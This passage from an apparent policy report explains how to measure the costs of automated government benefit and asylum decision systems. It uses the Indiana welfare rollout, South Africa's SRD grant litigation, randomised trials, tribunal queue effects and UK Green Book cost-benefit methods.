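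Suppose instead that 33 per cent of the people who appealed had been wrongly refused. Out of 1,000 appeals, 330 should have succeeded, but only about 10 did, so appeals corrected at most about 3 per cent of the errors. The 33 per cent and the appeal success rate both come from one side of a lawsuit, and the 33 per cent may not apply to the people who appealed. Even if only 10 per cent of them had been wrongly refused, appeals would have left about nine in ten of those errors uncorrected.

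An appeal that consults the same databases will tend to repeat the original error. If an applicant collects R1,000 for a neighbour, for example, the bank check may count it as his income, and an appeal that repeats the check will find the same R1,000 and refuse him again. Two independent checks that each miss 10 per cent of errors will together miss only 1 per cent, but running one check twice on unchanged data will still miss 10 per cent. The Dutch courts likewise applied the same strict rule as the benefits office, although the tribunal that heard Robodebt appeals did find that scheme's flaw.

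If appeals merely repeat the first decision, an evaluator can't calculate the earlier bounds in the same way. If the agency refuses 10,000 people, 1,000 appeal and 10 win, those 10 refusals are known errors. The other 990 appellants may also have been wrongly refused, as may the 9,000 people who never appealed, so the error rate among refusals could be anywhere from 0.1 to 100 per cent. To narrow that range, staff would have to ask a random sample of refused applicants what each deposit was for.

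In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria found several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. Judge Leonard Twala said the system's design had an "ulterior purpose" of excluding people (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people*). He ordered the government to accept applications in person, to increase the grant progressively and to raise the income limit in line with the cost of living.

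The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The National Treasury warned that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, while the judges questioned whether people too poor to own a phone should have to apply online, as Damons (2026) reported in *South Africa*. The Treasury's figure, which consists mostly of transfers to recipients, is relevant to what the country can afford but does not show whether the existing checks are accurate.

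The court had still not ruled by 25 November, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). About 8 million people were then receiving the grant, which the government has extended until March 2028. The social development department has a permanent replacement ready, but the Treasury has insisted on waiting for the judgment.

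## How can we tell that the system caused the extra cost?

A re-decision audit can estimate how many of an agency's refusals are wrong, but not how many of those errors the software caused. Staff made mistakes before the agency adopted the software, and tribunals already had backlogs. To attribute a cost to the system, an evaluator has to show that the cost would not have arisen without it.

A rise in appeals after a launch is weak evidence that the system caused it. Asylum appeals more than tripled during the UK's 2023 drive, but the Home Office was also making far more decisions, which would have brought more appeals even if every decision had been correct. A recession, a new law, a staff shortage or a free advice line can also change the number of appeals in the same month as a launch.

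Let Y₁ be the cost over some period with the system, and Y₀ the cost over the same period without it. The system's effect is

Y₁ − Y₀

Nobody can observe the cost of the same cases both with and without the system, because the agency either used the system on them or did not. The designs in this section are different ways of estimating Y₀, the cost without the system. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) call this baseline the "bureaucratic counterfactual" in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, because an agency without a predictive model would usually fall back on manual rules and staff judgement.

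### Comparing places or benefits over time

If an agency launches its software everywhere on one day, the evaluator can look for a control series, meaning figures that the same outside events affect but the software does not. Suppose monthly appeals about a benefit that uses the software rise from 1,000 to 1,400, while appeals about a similar benefit without it rise from 1,000 to 1,300. The estimated effect is

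(1,400 − 1,000) − (1,300 − 1,000) = 100 appeals a month

With a simple before-and-after comparison, we would have attributed all 400 to the software. Economists call the better calculation difference-in-differences. It needs several years of earlier figures to show that the two series used to move together, and it fails if something else affects only one of them, such as a court ruling about the first benefit. This is common because governments often introduce software as part of a wider reform. Liu and colleagues give the example of risk scores in American bail hearings, which were introduced alongside other efforts to jail fewer people before trial, so it is hard to tell how much the scores contributed.

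If a system reaches different areas at different times, the areas still waiting for it can act as controls. An article on the LSE blog describes how a researcher used this method to study Universal Credit, which replaced several British benefits, by tracking landlords' legal actions to evict tenants in 323 English local authorities. The government had published research on how the reform affected employment, but little on housing. *Navigating the housing insecurity maze*, in Scottish Housing News, reports that the reform's arrival was associated with more eviction actions and more people asking Citizens Advice for help with rent arrears. The study covers the whole reform, including its rules and payment dates, so it can't isolate the effect of the computer system.

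Staggered rollouts can give misleading results if the agency starts with the areas where it expects the fewest problems, or if later areas change their behaviour before the system arrives. They also stop being useful once every area has the system. This did not happen in Indiana, because the state abandoned the rollout of its welfare system partway through.

### Indiana's welfare system, county by county

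In December 2006 Indiana gave IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to help process welfare applications and renewals. The state hoped to reduce fraud, cut administrative costs and make applying more convenient. Previously, a local caseworker guided each family through the process. Under the new system people applied online or by phone, their cases became tasks in a computerised queue, and they spoke to a different person each time they called. About 1,500 of the agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres. The state still made the final decisions, but a single missing document could lead to a refusal, and the refusal notices did not list what was missing.

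The system reached 12 counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 that May. Call centres left tens of thousands of calls unanswered, and documents piled up. Indiana halted the expansion in January 2009, when the system covered 59 of 92 counties and 48 per cent of the state's caseload.

Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, used the unfinished rollout to measure the system's effect. They had monthly records for nearly three million people on three programmes: the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps people buy food; Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), which pays cash to poor families with children; and Medicaid. They left out the two most populous counties, which had never received the system and were too unlike the rest. In simplified form, their model is

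log(enrolment) = county effect + month effect + β × D + other factors

D is 1 once the system has reached a county and 0 otherwise. β is the estimated effect of the new system. The county effect accounts for lasting differences between counties, such as one being poorer than another, and the month effect accounts for changes across the whole state. The method assumes that, without IBM's system, enrolment would have changed in the same way in both groups of counties. SNAP enrolment in the two groups had changed in the same way for about 18 years before the launch.

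Comparing counties with and without the system mattered because the rollout coincided with a recession. Six months after the launch, the share of people receiving SNAP had fallen by 10 per cent in the first group of counties but by 3 per cent or less in the later ones. Enrolment was climbing in the counties without the system, so an official who looked only at the later counties could have underestimated the harm. Suppose enrolment would have risen by 15 per cent without the system but fell by 2 per cent with it. Enrolment is then 0.98 ÷ 1.15, or 85 per cent, of what it would have been, which is a loss of 15 per cent.

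Wu and Meyer estimated these changes in the number of people enrolled:

| Programme | Usual time between renewals | One year after launch | Average over three years | Six years after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TANF | 6 months | −24% | −19% | No difference |
| SNAP | 6 to 12 months | −15% | −10% | −3%, not statistically significant |
| Medicaid | 12 months | −4% | −3% | −2% |

Losses were largest in the programmes where people had to renew most often. To check whether this was because TANF recipients were poorer and less able to cope, Wu and Meyer looked at people who received all three benefits before the launch. Over three years, their enrolment fell by 11.5 per cent in TANF and 4.2 per cent in SNAP, and barely changed in Medicaid. Since these were the same people, the difference must have come mostly from the programmes' procedures.

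The system removed different kinds of people at different stages. People who left SNAP in the IBM counties had incomes about 8 per cent lower than people who left elsewhere, and were 5 per cent more likely to have a disabled person in the household. Among new applicants, the better-off were more likely to drop out. An average across everyone still enrolled would have suggested that the system was directing help to needier people, and would have hidden that it was also pushing out some of the neediest.

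Some people who lost benefits may not have been entitled to them. The share of SNAP cases that were overpaid fell sharply in Indiana after 2008 compared with the rest of the country. Wu and Meyer still concluded that the system was poorly designed, because the wrongful losses were concentrated among people in greater need.

Indiana ended the contract in December 2009 and returned eligibility work to local offices, with more face-to-face help. SNAP enrolment mostly recovered. TANF enrolment recovered fully, probably because most of the people enrolled in 2007 would have reached its time limits by then anyway. Medicaid enrolment was still 2 per cent lower four years after the state scrapped the system.

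The SNAP result is well supported. Wu and Meyer found a similar result when they added counties across the state border to the comparison. They also built a "synthetic" Indiana, a weighted mix of other states that matched Indiana's SNAP enrolment before the launch, and found a gap of about 10 per cent at its widest. A 15 per cent loss in counties with 48 per cent of the caseload would produce a statewide gap of only about 7 per cent. The counties without the system may also have lost some enrolment, or the mix of states may not have matched Indiana perfectly.

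The Medicaid result is less certain. The system was introduced in whole groups of neighbouring counties, and when Wu and Meyer allowed for this by treating the state as six regions, the effect was no longer statistically significant. They also tested enrolment in programmes that IBM did not handle. Social Security and Medicare enrolment did not change, as expected, but enrolment in a federal disability and old-age benefit fell by 2 or 3 per cent. That could mean that the two groups of counties differed in some other way. Wu and Meyer suggest instead that people no longer heard about other programmes from a caseworker. If so, the system also harmed access to benefits it did not handle.

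The study measured the combined effect of software, call centres and staff transfers, so it can't show what better software alone would have achieved. It also didn't count appeals or put a price on the harm. But the same method would work for appeals, eviction cases or visits to food banks if somebody recorded them by county and month.

### Randomising which cases get the software

If the agency randomly chooses which cases get the software, much as the Board of Veterans' Appeals chose drafts for review, the evaluator no longer has to assume that the two groups would have changed in the same way without it. The evaluator can then test a predictive tool as an intervention, as Liu and colleagues recommend, by measuring what changed for people once staff had it. They note that a data-driven student advising programme at Georgia State University raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points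 in a six-year randomised trial. A non-randomised study of a Wisconsin system that predicts which pupils will drop out suggested little or no benefit.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial of this kind in child protection. In a large Colorado county, teams of social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. A tool scored each child from 1 to 20 on the chance of entering foster care within two years. For 17 months, teams could see the scores for randomly chosen households, and each household stayed in the same group if somebody reported it again. The trial covered 4,681 children.

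Grimon and Mills measured the results in statewide hospital records, which the agency did not control. Children whose scores were available had 21 per cent fewer hospital visits for injuries, or about one fewer for every 29 children. A combined index of possible signs of abuse and neglect fell by 0.05 standard deviations, about a ninth of the gap between children who went into foster care and those who did not.

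The evidence is encouraging but not overwhelming. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference in the index at least as large as the one observed about 5 per cent of the time. For injuries, the figure is 7 per cent. The researchers chose the index's components in advance, but not how to combine them.

The agency could easily have missed this benefit. Teams investigated about as many families as before and did not investigate high-scoring children more often, and the number of new reports about the children did not change detectably. Testing how accurately the score predicted foster care would not have revealed it, because the teams seem to have used the score to think harder about each family, not as an instruction. The same trial design could also detect harm that an agency's own figures miss.

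To run a trial of this kind, the agency must be able to switch the software on or off for each case, and it must follow cases until their appeals finish. It also needs a lot of cases, because successful appeals are rare. Suppose 3 per cent of cases handled without the software end in a successful appeal, and the software raises this to 4 per cent. The agency would need about 5,300 cases in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase.

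Staff can also distort the comparison by carrying habits from one case to the next. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) discusses an American trial in which a single judge saw a risk score only for even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to be consistent might ignore the score, or apply its logic to the odd-numbered cases too. In one of the paper's models, a judge follows the scores only after seeing them in more than a certain share of cases. If that share is 60 per cent, a trial that provides scores in half the cases will show no effect, yet a full launch could change many decisions. The model is theoretical, but it gives a good reason to randomise staff or whole offices as well as cases.

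### Everybody waits in the same queue

A more serious weakness of randomising cases is that it can miss harm to people in other cases, because everyone who appeals joins the same queue.

Suppose a tribunal can hear 1,000 cases a week and normally receives 1,000, all from one agency. The agency tries out new software on a random half of its cases. The half that staff decide without the software still produces 500 appeals a week, but the other half now produces 700. The tribunal receives 1,200 cases a week and hears 1,000. After 50 weeks:

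extra cases waiting: 200 × 50 = 10,000

extra wait for a new appellant: 10,000 ÷ 1,000 = 10 weeks

The trial correctly measures 200 extra appeals a week. But if the evaluator compares the two groups' waiting times, the estimated effect will be zero, because the tribunal hears cases in order and everybody waits ten weeks longer.

The extra wait grew steadily from nothing to ten weeks, so it averaged five weeks over the period. The 25,000 people who appealed against ordinary staff decisions therefore waited a combined 125,000 extra weeks because of the software, even though it was not used in their cases.

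Switching off the software would not end the delay. The tribunal would again receive and hear 1,000 cases a week, so the backlog of 10,000 cases would never clear. Over the next 50 weeks, another 50,000 people would each wait ten extra weeks. That adds up to 500,000 weeks, more than the 300,000 extra weeks that all appellants waited during the trial. To clear the backlog within those 50 weeks, the tribunal would have to hear 200 more cases a week, at its own expense.

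A small pilot might not create a queue. Suppose the tribunal can handle 1,000 cases a week and normally receives 950. A pilot covering 8 per cent of the agency's decisions adds 20 appeals a week without lengthening anyone's wait. A full launch adds 250, which brings the total to 1,200 and produces the same ten-week delay. Scaling up the pilot's zero delay would wrongly predict no delay at full launch.

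*Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions* (Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues, 2024) studies the same problem in programmes where a limited number of staff help people on demand, such as a phone service that supports tuberculosis patients in Kenya. If staffing stays fixed, each participant benefits less once enrolment passes a certain point, and adding participants can even make a trial less likely to detect a real benefit. The paper recommends that trials report how quickly people received help. Evaluators of automated decisions should likewise report how busy the helpline and the tribunal were, since a system may work well only when the helpline is quiet.

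Appeals in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and some disabled people, show how badly a shared queue can grow. Third-level appeals, which a judge hears, rose from 41,733 in 2010 to 432,534 in 2014, according to the Medicare Rights Center. Appeals about hospital and other inpatient stays made up about two-thirds of the increase. The law required a decision within 90 days, but the average wait rose from 95 days in 2009 to 819 in 2016, according to *GAO* in Becker's ASC Review. Patients waited as well as hospitals and doctors, according to *Need to appeal your Medicare claim?* from CBS News.

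The government attributed the growth partly to stricter checks, including a programme in which contractors searched hospital payment records for errors, and partly to hospitals and doctors becoming more willing to appeal (KFF Health News' *Medicare’s Efforts To Curb Backlog Of Appeals Not Sufficient, GAO Reports*). We can't tell from the totals how much of the delay the checks caused. GAO's *Medicare Fee-For-Service* (2016) found that winning an appeal over a recurring claim, such as monthly rental of oxygen equipment, generally did not settle the related claims, so one disputed decision could put many cases into the queue.

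### Randomising whole queues

To measure the harm to other appellants, an evaluator has to compare queues with and without the system. The agency would have to choose whole tribunal regions at random, each with its own judges and waiting list, and introduce the software in every office that sends appeals there. Randomising individual offices is not enough if they all send their appeals to the same tribunal, because they share one queue.

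A two-level design, which Raji and Liu also discuss, gives the most information. The agency first decides at random what share of cases in each region the software will handle, perhaps none in some regions and half in others, and then chooses those cases at random. Suppose people wait 20 weeks in regions without the software. In regions where it handles half the cases, people wait 30 weeks whether or not it handles theirs. Comparing the two groups within a region shows no effect on waiting. Comparing people whose cases the software didn't handle across the two kinds of region shows the ten-week delay.

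Grimon and Mills tried a simpler check for harm to families without scores. They looked at whether these families did worse on days when the teams had scores for many others, which might have taken up the investigators' time. They found no sign of this, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule it out.

Randomising offices or regions requires far more cases than randomising individuals, because cases in the same place tend to resemble each other. With m cases in each office, and a correlation of ρ between cases in the same office, the number of cases needed grows by a factor of

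1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 offices, 500 cases in each and a correlation of just 0.02 between cases in the same office, clustering inflates the variance by a factor of about 11, so the 10,000 cases carry only as much information as about 900 independent ones.

The number of regions matters even more. If an agency randomly picks three of its six tribunal regions for the software, there are only 20 possible choices. Even if the software had no effect, the three chosen regions would have the three longest waits one time in 20, and no result could be more extreme than that.

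Large randomised studies of government systems are possible. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) used large-scale randomised and natural experiments to study stricter biometric identity checks in India's biggest social protection programme. Corruption fell, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms.

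If judges hear cases by video from anywhere in the country, there may be only one national queue and no region to compare it with. The evaluator can then randomise cases to measure the extra appeals, and use the tribunal's capacity to calculate the extra wait, as in the example above. This estimate is much better than recording a delay of zero, but it is rough because it depends on assumptions about how the tribunal responds. If the tribunal hires more judges, for instance, its spending will rise instead of people's waiting times.

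### When appeals fall

A well-designed study might show that the system reduced appeals rather than increased them. Like a falling reversal rate, fewer appeals could mean either that decisions improved or that people were discouraged from appealing.

Take the agency from the previous section, which refused 10,000 claims, 2,400 of them wrongly, and faced 1,000 appeals, of which 600 succeeded. After it introduces new software, appeals fall to 700. In one version of events, the software halves the number of wrongful denials. In the other, it makes just as many, but sends a confusing letter that halves the share of wrongly refused people who appeal. In both versions, the same 400 people who were rightly refused still appeal:

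| | Before | Better decisions | Discouraged appellants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 10,000 | 8,800 | 10,000 |
| Wrongful denials | 2,400 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| Appeals | 1,000 | 700 | 700 |
| Successful appeals | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| Reversal rate | 60% | 43% | 43% |
| Errors among refusals nobody appealed | 20% | 11% | 23% |

The tribunal's figures are identical in the last two columns, so an agency could point to fewer appeals, fewer defeats and a lower reversal rate even if it had corrected nothing. The number of refusals differs between the two columns, but outside a randomised trial it could also differ because different people applied.

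Re-deciding a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed would distinguish the two explanations. In a sample of 400, auditors would expect to find about 44 errors if decisions had improved and about 90 if people had been giving up. The agency should run the same audit on cases decided without the software to separate the software's effect from other changes.

The agency could also offer help to a random sample of people it has refused. Suppose it phones 1,000 of them to explain how to appeal, and 130 do so, compared with 70 in a similar group that gets no call. If the group that got the call also wins 40 more appeals, the calls revealed about 40 wrongful denials that would otherwise have gone unchallenged. If hardly any of the extra appeals succeed, discouragement is probably a smaller problem, provided the tribunal is good at spotting errors.

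If many people return soon after a refusal and qualify with unchanged circumstances, the refusal was probably wrong. *Program Recertification Costs* (Homonoff and Somerville, 2021) studied people who had to attend an interview to keep receiving SNAP. Those with interviews later in the month had less time to reschedule a missed interview, and were over 20 per cent less likely to renew successfully. Households that lost SNAP because of a later date missed out on an average of $600 over the following year. Most soon enrolled again, though a quarter stayed off the programme for more than a year. An interview date has nothing to do with whether somebody is poor enough to qualify, and the study found that the households removed because of a late date were as needy as the average participant. It is harder to tell whether a decision was wrong when people never return, as with those who stopped claiming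 tax credits after an audit.

Agencies can also collect simpler evidence, such as counts of undelivered letters, unfinished appeal forms, and appeals that arrive just after the deadline. If these rise while appeals fall, the agency has good reason to suspect that people are struggling to appeal. Long waits can also put people off. A system that overloads a tribunal with cases in its first year might seem to improve in its second, because people hear how long an appeal takes and decide not to appeal.

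## How wide should the evaluation be, and how are the costs added up?

An evaluation should follow each case to its final result and count everyone's costs along the way. It can stop when nothing left out could change the decision. A trial, or a comparison between places, can show how many extra errors and appeals a system causes. The evaluator must then choose which costs of those errors and appeals to count, and that choice alone can change the result from a saving to a loss.

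Imagine an agency that decides 100,000 benefit claims a year. Staff decisions cost £50 a claim, and 6 per cent of claims are wrongly denied. Software would cost £20 a claim and wrongly deny 9 per cent. Under either method, 40 per cent of the wrongly denied people appeal and win, and each appeal costs the parties £1,500 in total. The rest give up and lose £2,000 each in benefit. For simplicity, the example assumes that wrongful payments and unsuccessful appeals are the same under both methods.

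| Costs counted | Staff | Software | Effect of switching to software |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decisions | £5.0m | £2.0m | Saves £3.0m |
| First decisions and appeals | £8.6m | £7.4m | Saves £1.2m |
| First decisions, appeals and benefits wrongly withheld | £15.8m | £18.2m | Loses £2.4m |

The agency calculates a saving of £3.0 million because it counts only first decisions. But the software wrongly denies 3,000 more people, which leads to 1,200 more appeals, and including the cost of those appeals reduces the saving to £1.2 million. The other 1,800 people never receive money they are entitled to, and counting that money turns the saving into a loss of £2.4 million.

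On average, a wrongful denial costs £600 in appeals (40 per cent of £1,500) and £1,200 in lost benefit (60 per cent of £2,000). The saving therefore disappears when the software's error rate reaches:

counting appeals: 6% + £3.0m ÷ (100,000 × £600) = 11%

counting appeals and withheld benefits: 6% + £3.0m ÷ (100,000 × £1,800) = 7.7%

*The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance on judging spending proposals, calls a figure like this a switching value. Anyone who doubts the 9 per cent estimate can see how far off it would have to be to change the result.

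### Map the route to a final result

The evaluator needs to trace every route a case can take before pricing anything. The National Audit Office's *Data visualisation* does this for the UK asylum system, showing the stages, the outcomes and the responsible bodies. For example, a claimant who loses at the First-tier Tribunal can ask for permission to appeal to the Upper Tribunal on a point of law.

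The map also shows how cases can return to earlier stages, which a list of stages would miss. The Home Office can reconsider its own refusal, and the Upper Tribunal can return a case to the First-tier Tribunal. Someone who has lost every appeal can send the Home Office new evidence any number of times, and each submission may lead to a fresh decision and another right of appeal.

The evaluator then estimates what share of cases reach each stage and what the stage costs. In the worked case, the average cost of a claim is:

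staff: £50 + (0.06 × 0.40 × £1,500) = £86

software: £20 + (0.09 × 0.40 × £1,500) = £74

Each £20 decision therefore brings an average of £54 in appeal costs with it.

A map also needs limits, and the auditors left out resettlement schemes, people who enter the country irregularly but never claim asylum, and government efforts to deter migration. Those limits would suit an evaluation of a tool that summarises interviews, since it is unlikely to affect any of these things, but not an evaluation of a policy meant to reduce arrivals.

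### List everybody who pays or gains

The Green Book divides those who bear costs into five groups: the body making the proposal, other public bodies, households, businesses, and other organisations such as charities. It states that a proposal is not good value if it merely moves costs from one part of the public sector to another. By that test, the agency in the worked case could not present the full £3.0 million as a saving even if it ignored the costs to claimants.

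The asylum system has no single budget, so the National Audit Office added up what the Home Office and the Ministry of Justice spent on it in 2024–25 and estimated the total at about £4.9 billion. The five largest items come to £4.6 billion, and most of the rest is overheads, with smaller sums for things like legal aid and a helpline. The estimate does not fully cover councils' spending on schooling, language support and social care. An evaluator should give an unknown cost like this its own line, with a rough range, because leaving it out amounts to counting it as zero.

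Nationality and residence can also affect whose losses are counted. The Green Book counts effects on UK residents, so an evaluation that followed it strictly would leave out the losses of somebody abroad whose visa application the Home Office wrongly refused. An evaluation of a visa system could report those losses separately, so that ministers at least know how large they are.

The same list should include people who gain. Suppose a national agency's software renews 600,000 people's benefits from wage records, so claimants no longer fill in a form for a local office. If each renewal saves the claimant an hour worth £15 and a local caseworker 20 minutes at £25 an hour, the software saves claimants £9 million and local offices £5 million. Neither saving appears in the national agency's accounts. Some people will also keep benefits they would have lost by not returning a form. The evaluator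 should subtract from these gains the cost of renewing people who no longer qualify.

### Count correct results, not decisions

Cost per decision makes a quick wrong answer look better than a slow right one. A fairer measure is the cost per correctly settled case, meaning all the counted costs divided by the number of cases that end with the right result. Successful appeals count as correctly settled, because the person gets the right answer in the end:

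staff: £8.6m ÷ 96,400 = about £89

software: £7.4m ÷ 94,600 = about £78

The gap has shrunk from £30 to £11, but the software still looks cheaper. An average like this can hide a poor bargain, because the software also leaves 1,800 more cases wrongly decided. Keeping the staff would cost £1.2 million more and settle those cases correctly, or £667 for each extra correct result. Ministers may well think it worth £667 to give somebody the £2,000 she is entitled to. An evaluation should therefore report both the average and the cost of each extra correct result.

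These figures exclude withheld benefits. Including them makes staff cheaper than software instead, at about £164 per correctly settled case compared with £192. But this counts each uncorrected error twice, as money lost and as a case missing from the denominator, so the totals in the first table are a better guide when withheld benefits are included.

### Follow cases until the last appeal or ban has ended

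The evaluation should last at least as long as the slowest common appeal or the longest lockout, because a short study can miss most of the outcomes. In the National Audit Office's sample of 5,000 asylum claims from January 2023, only about 35 per cent had a first decision within 12 months, and 56 per cent still had no final result by September 2025, 32 months later.

Unfinished cases also distort averages. In the same sample, 1,036 people appealed, and about two-thirds of them were still waiting in September 2025. The finished appeals had taken a median of 10 months, but quick appeals finish first, so the typical wait is probably longer. An evaluator who used 10 months to estimate the cost of accommodation would probably underestimate it.

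The Green Book assesses most proposals over ten years, which is long enough to include a two-year tax credit ban or a ten-year re-entry ban. It discounts later costs by 3.5 per cent a year, so £2,000 lost in five years' time counts as about £1,680 today.

An agency cannot wait ten years to decide whether to keep its software. It can follow all the cases decided in one month to the end, using older cases to forecast the stages they have not reached and replacing the forecasts with real results as they arrive. Following a single group of cases also avoids comparing this year's first decisions with appeals against decisions made two years ago.

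### Link each person's records

An evaluator following a case between organisations has to match the appellant in one database to the claimant in another. The National Audit Office found that the Home Office, the courts service and councils had no shared case number. The Home Office and the courts service had found ways to link some of their data, but nobody could track a case directly through the whole system. Councils did not always learn that somebody had moved into or out of their area. The Home Office could not supply outcomes for people who sent in new evidence after losing their appeals, or say how many people in the system received no state support.

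An identification number shared across the datasets would solve much of the matching problem. Without one, an evaluator can start with a random sample, match people by name and birth date, and check doubtful matches by hand. The people who are hardest to match need the most attention. Someone who has moved house, for example, is more likely to have missed a letter and lost her benefit, and also more likely to be missing from the linked data because her addresses differ.

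In a sample of 2,000 claims handled by the software, the evaluator would expect about 180 wrongful denials and 72 successful appeals. That is enough to estimate roughly what appeals cost, but too few to measure rare, expensive outcomes. If one wrongful denial in 50 led to an eviction, the sample would contain only three or four evictions, so the evaluator would need to search court or housing records for a much larger group.

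### Put a price on waiting

The simplest way to put a cost on a late payment is to calculate interest. Marian, the claimant whose payments of £100 a week stopped for 48 weeks, received the money an average of 24 weeks late. At the Green Book's rate of 3.5 per cent, that delay is worth about £78. Borrowing the money on an overdraft at 40 per cent would have cost her almost £900. The Green Book rate is meant for comparing costs to society in different years, not for measuring what a person with no savings pays to borrow.

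Waiting can also reduce what people earn afterwards. In *Does Delay Cause Decay?*, David Autor and colleagues (2015) studied applicants for US disability insurance. These applicants have good reason not to work while they wait, because earning too much can lead to a denial. Chance largely determined whether an applicant got a fast or a slow examiner. Waiting 2.1 months longer for a first decision reduced later earnings by $178 a year, or about 5 per cent. If the loss lasted five years, each extra month of waiting would cost an applicant about $420.

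Evidence of this kind can favour software. Suppose the software in the worked case decides every claim a month sooner. This saves 100,000 months of waiting, while its 1,200 extra appeals, at 37 weeks each, add only about 10,000. If a month's wait costs everyone the same, the time saved offsets the £2.4 million loss once that cost reaches about £27. An evaluator who priced only the delays caused by appeals would miss this benefit, which could change the conclusion.

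For asylum claims, researchers agree that long waits reduce employment but disagree about why. *When lives are put on hold* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Lawrence, 2016) studied refugees who had applied in Switzerland between 1994 and 2004. Swiss officials tended to decide similar claims in batches, so two people who arrived at almost the same time could wait for very different periods. Each extra year of waiting reduced later employment by 4 to 5 percentage points, a large effect given that only about 21 per cent of the refugees had jobs on average (Immigration Policy Lab, *Lives on Hold*). The effect was similar for men and women and for refugees of different ages and origins, so the researchers thought that waiting had discouraged people.

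Hvidtfeldt, Schultz-Nielsen and colleagues (2018), in *An estimate of the effect of waiting time in the Danish asylum system*, tested another explanation on 14,528 refugees in Denmark, which is that those who wait longer for a residence permit may be less likely to have a job simply because they start looking later. If two people apply for asylum in the same week, and one gets a permit after a year and the other after two, then five years after applying the first has had four years to find work and the second has had three.

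To separate these effects, the researchers first compared refugees who had applied equally long ago, and found that employment was 3.2 points lower for each extra year of waiting. They found no detectable difference when they compared refugees who had held their permits equally long. Waiting seems to have postponed work without making people less employable. The researchers avoided a strong causal claim because refugees' individual characteristics could have affected both their wait and their job prospects.

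Swedish evidence supports the same conclusion. Åslund, Engdahl and Rosenqvist (2022), in *Limbo or Leverage?*, found that each extra month of waiting reduced earnings over the first four years by 2.3 per cent. One month is 2.1 per cent of four years, so the loss is about what the delay alone would produce. The version published in 2024 reports no evidence of harm to mental or physical health.

Amuedo-Dorantes and Bucheli (2026), in *Work Authorization Delays and Economic Integration of Asylum Seekers*, found much larger losses in the US, where asylum seekers must wait for a work permit. They estimated the effect of delay using the number of permit applications from other groups, which slowed the queue for everybody. Each extra week reduced annual income by about $1,300 among people who had been in the country for about eight years on average. This group earned only about $470 a week, so a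 week of lost work can't explain a loss of that size every year. They found almost no effect on low-income immigrants who had become citizens and needed no permit, which supports their method. But the years with long queues may have differed in other ways that affected asylum seekers more than citizens, so it is safer to treat $1,300 as a high estimate.

The Scandinavian results suggest that the cost of an asylum delay can be calculated fairly simply, as the value of the work a person would have done in that time plus the cost of supporting her. Part of that cost comes from work restrictions rather than the delay itself. Fasani, Frattini and Minale estimate that work bans on asylum seekers who reached Europe during the 2015 refugee crisis cost €37.6 billion in lost output. The UK normally bars asylum seekers from working, although some can get permission after 12 months. A government could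 reduce this cost by letting people work sooner, even if decisions took just as long.

British evaluators need good evidence to count such work as a gain. Under the Green Book, they should normally assume that a proposal doesn't increase the number of people working nationally, because whoever takes a new job leaves another. A department's chief economist can approve exceptions. Asylum decisions could plausibly qualify, since they let people work who weren't allowed to before.

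### Separate resource costs from transfers

Hainmueller's team roughly estimated that cutting the average Swiss asylum wait by 66 days would gain the government more than 5 million francs in lower benefit spending and extra tax, according to the Swiss National Science Foundation's *Shorter asylum procedures reduce unemployment* (2016). That figure is useful to a finance minister, but benefits and taxes are transfers. The gain to society is the extra work, and adding the tax to the full value of that work would count part of that value twice.

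The Green Book treats social security payments as transfers as well. An evaluator may leave them out of the cost-benefit calculation or enter them on both sides, as a loss to one party and an equal gain to the other. Either way, the worked case shows a net saving of £1.2 million, but the ratio of benefits to costs changes:

without transfers: £3.0m ÷ £1.8m = 1.67

with transfers on both sides: (£3.0m + £3.6m) ÷ (£1.8m + £3.6m) = 1.22

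An agency could choose whichever ratio suited it, so the evaluation should always show the net figure too.

It is harder to decide whether the £3.6 million in extra withheld benefits should count as a loss. On one view, which follows Posner's reasoning about fines, the taxpayers' gain cancels out the claimants' loss. If losing the money makes people ill or homeless, the evaluator should count the doctors' time and the temporary housing, but adding the missing benefit as well would partly count the same harm twice. Taxes also do some harm, such as discouraging work, so a pound the government doesn't need to raise may save society slightly more than a pound. The Green Book normally leaves this effect out because ministers set the total budget before comparing individual proposals.

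The opposing view, which Posner also recognised, starts from the programme's purpose. If only resource costs mattered, the cheapest benefit system would be one that paid nobody and heard no appeals. Agencies also don't treat transfers as neutral when they count the savings from stopping fraud. HMRC, for example, counted child benefit it would no longer pay as a gain when it calculated its 14:1 return. An agency that counts withholding £2,000 from an ineligible person as a saving should also count withholding it from an entitled person as a loss.

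Income matters too, because £2,000 usually makes more difference to a poor household than to an average one. The Green Book turns this into a welfare weight:

(national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3

If claimants' median income is 60 per cent of the national median, with both adjusted for household size, the weight is about 1.94. Each withheld pound then takes £1.94 of value from claimants and, if taxpayers have average incomes, gives taxpayers £1. The net loss is 94p in the pound, or £3.4 million in all, which turns the £1.2 million saving into a loss of £2.2 million. That is close to the £2.4 million loss from counting withheld benefits in full, although the weighted method still treats them as transfers.

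The software's saving disappears if each pound it wrongly withholds costs society more than about 33p. With these weights, that happens when claimants' median income is below about 80 per cent of the national median. Withheld money should therefore count in an evaluation of any benefit meant for people on low incomes, but the case for counting it is much weaker when a payment mostly goes to better-off households. The Green Book requires evaluators to show unweighted results beside weighted ones, so readers who disagree about the weights can still use the figures.

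### Stop when the missing items can't change the decision

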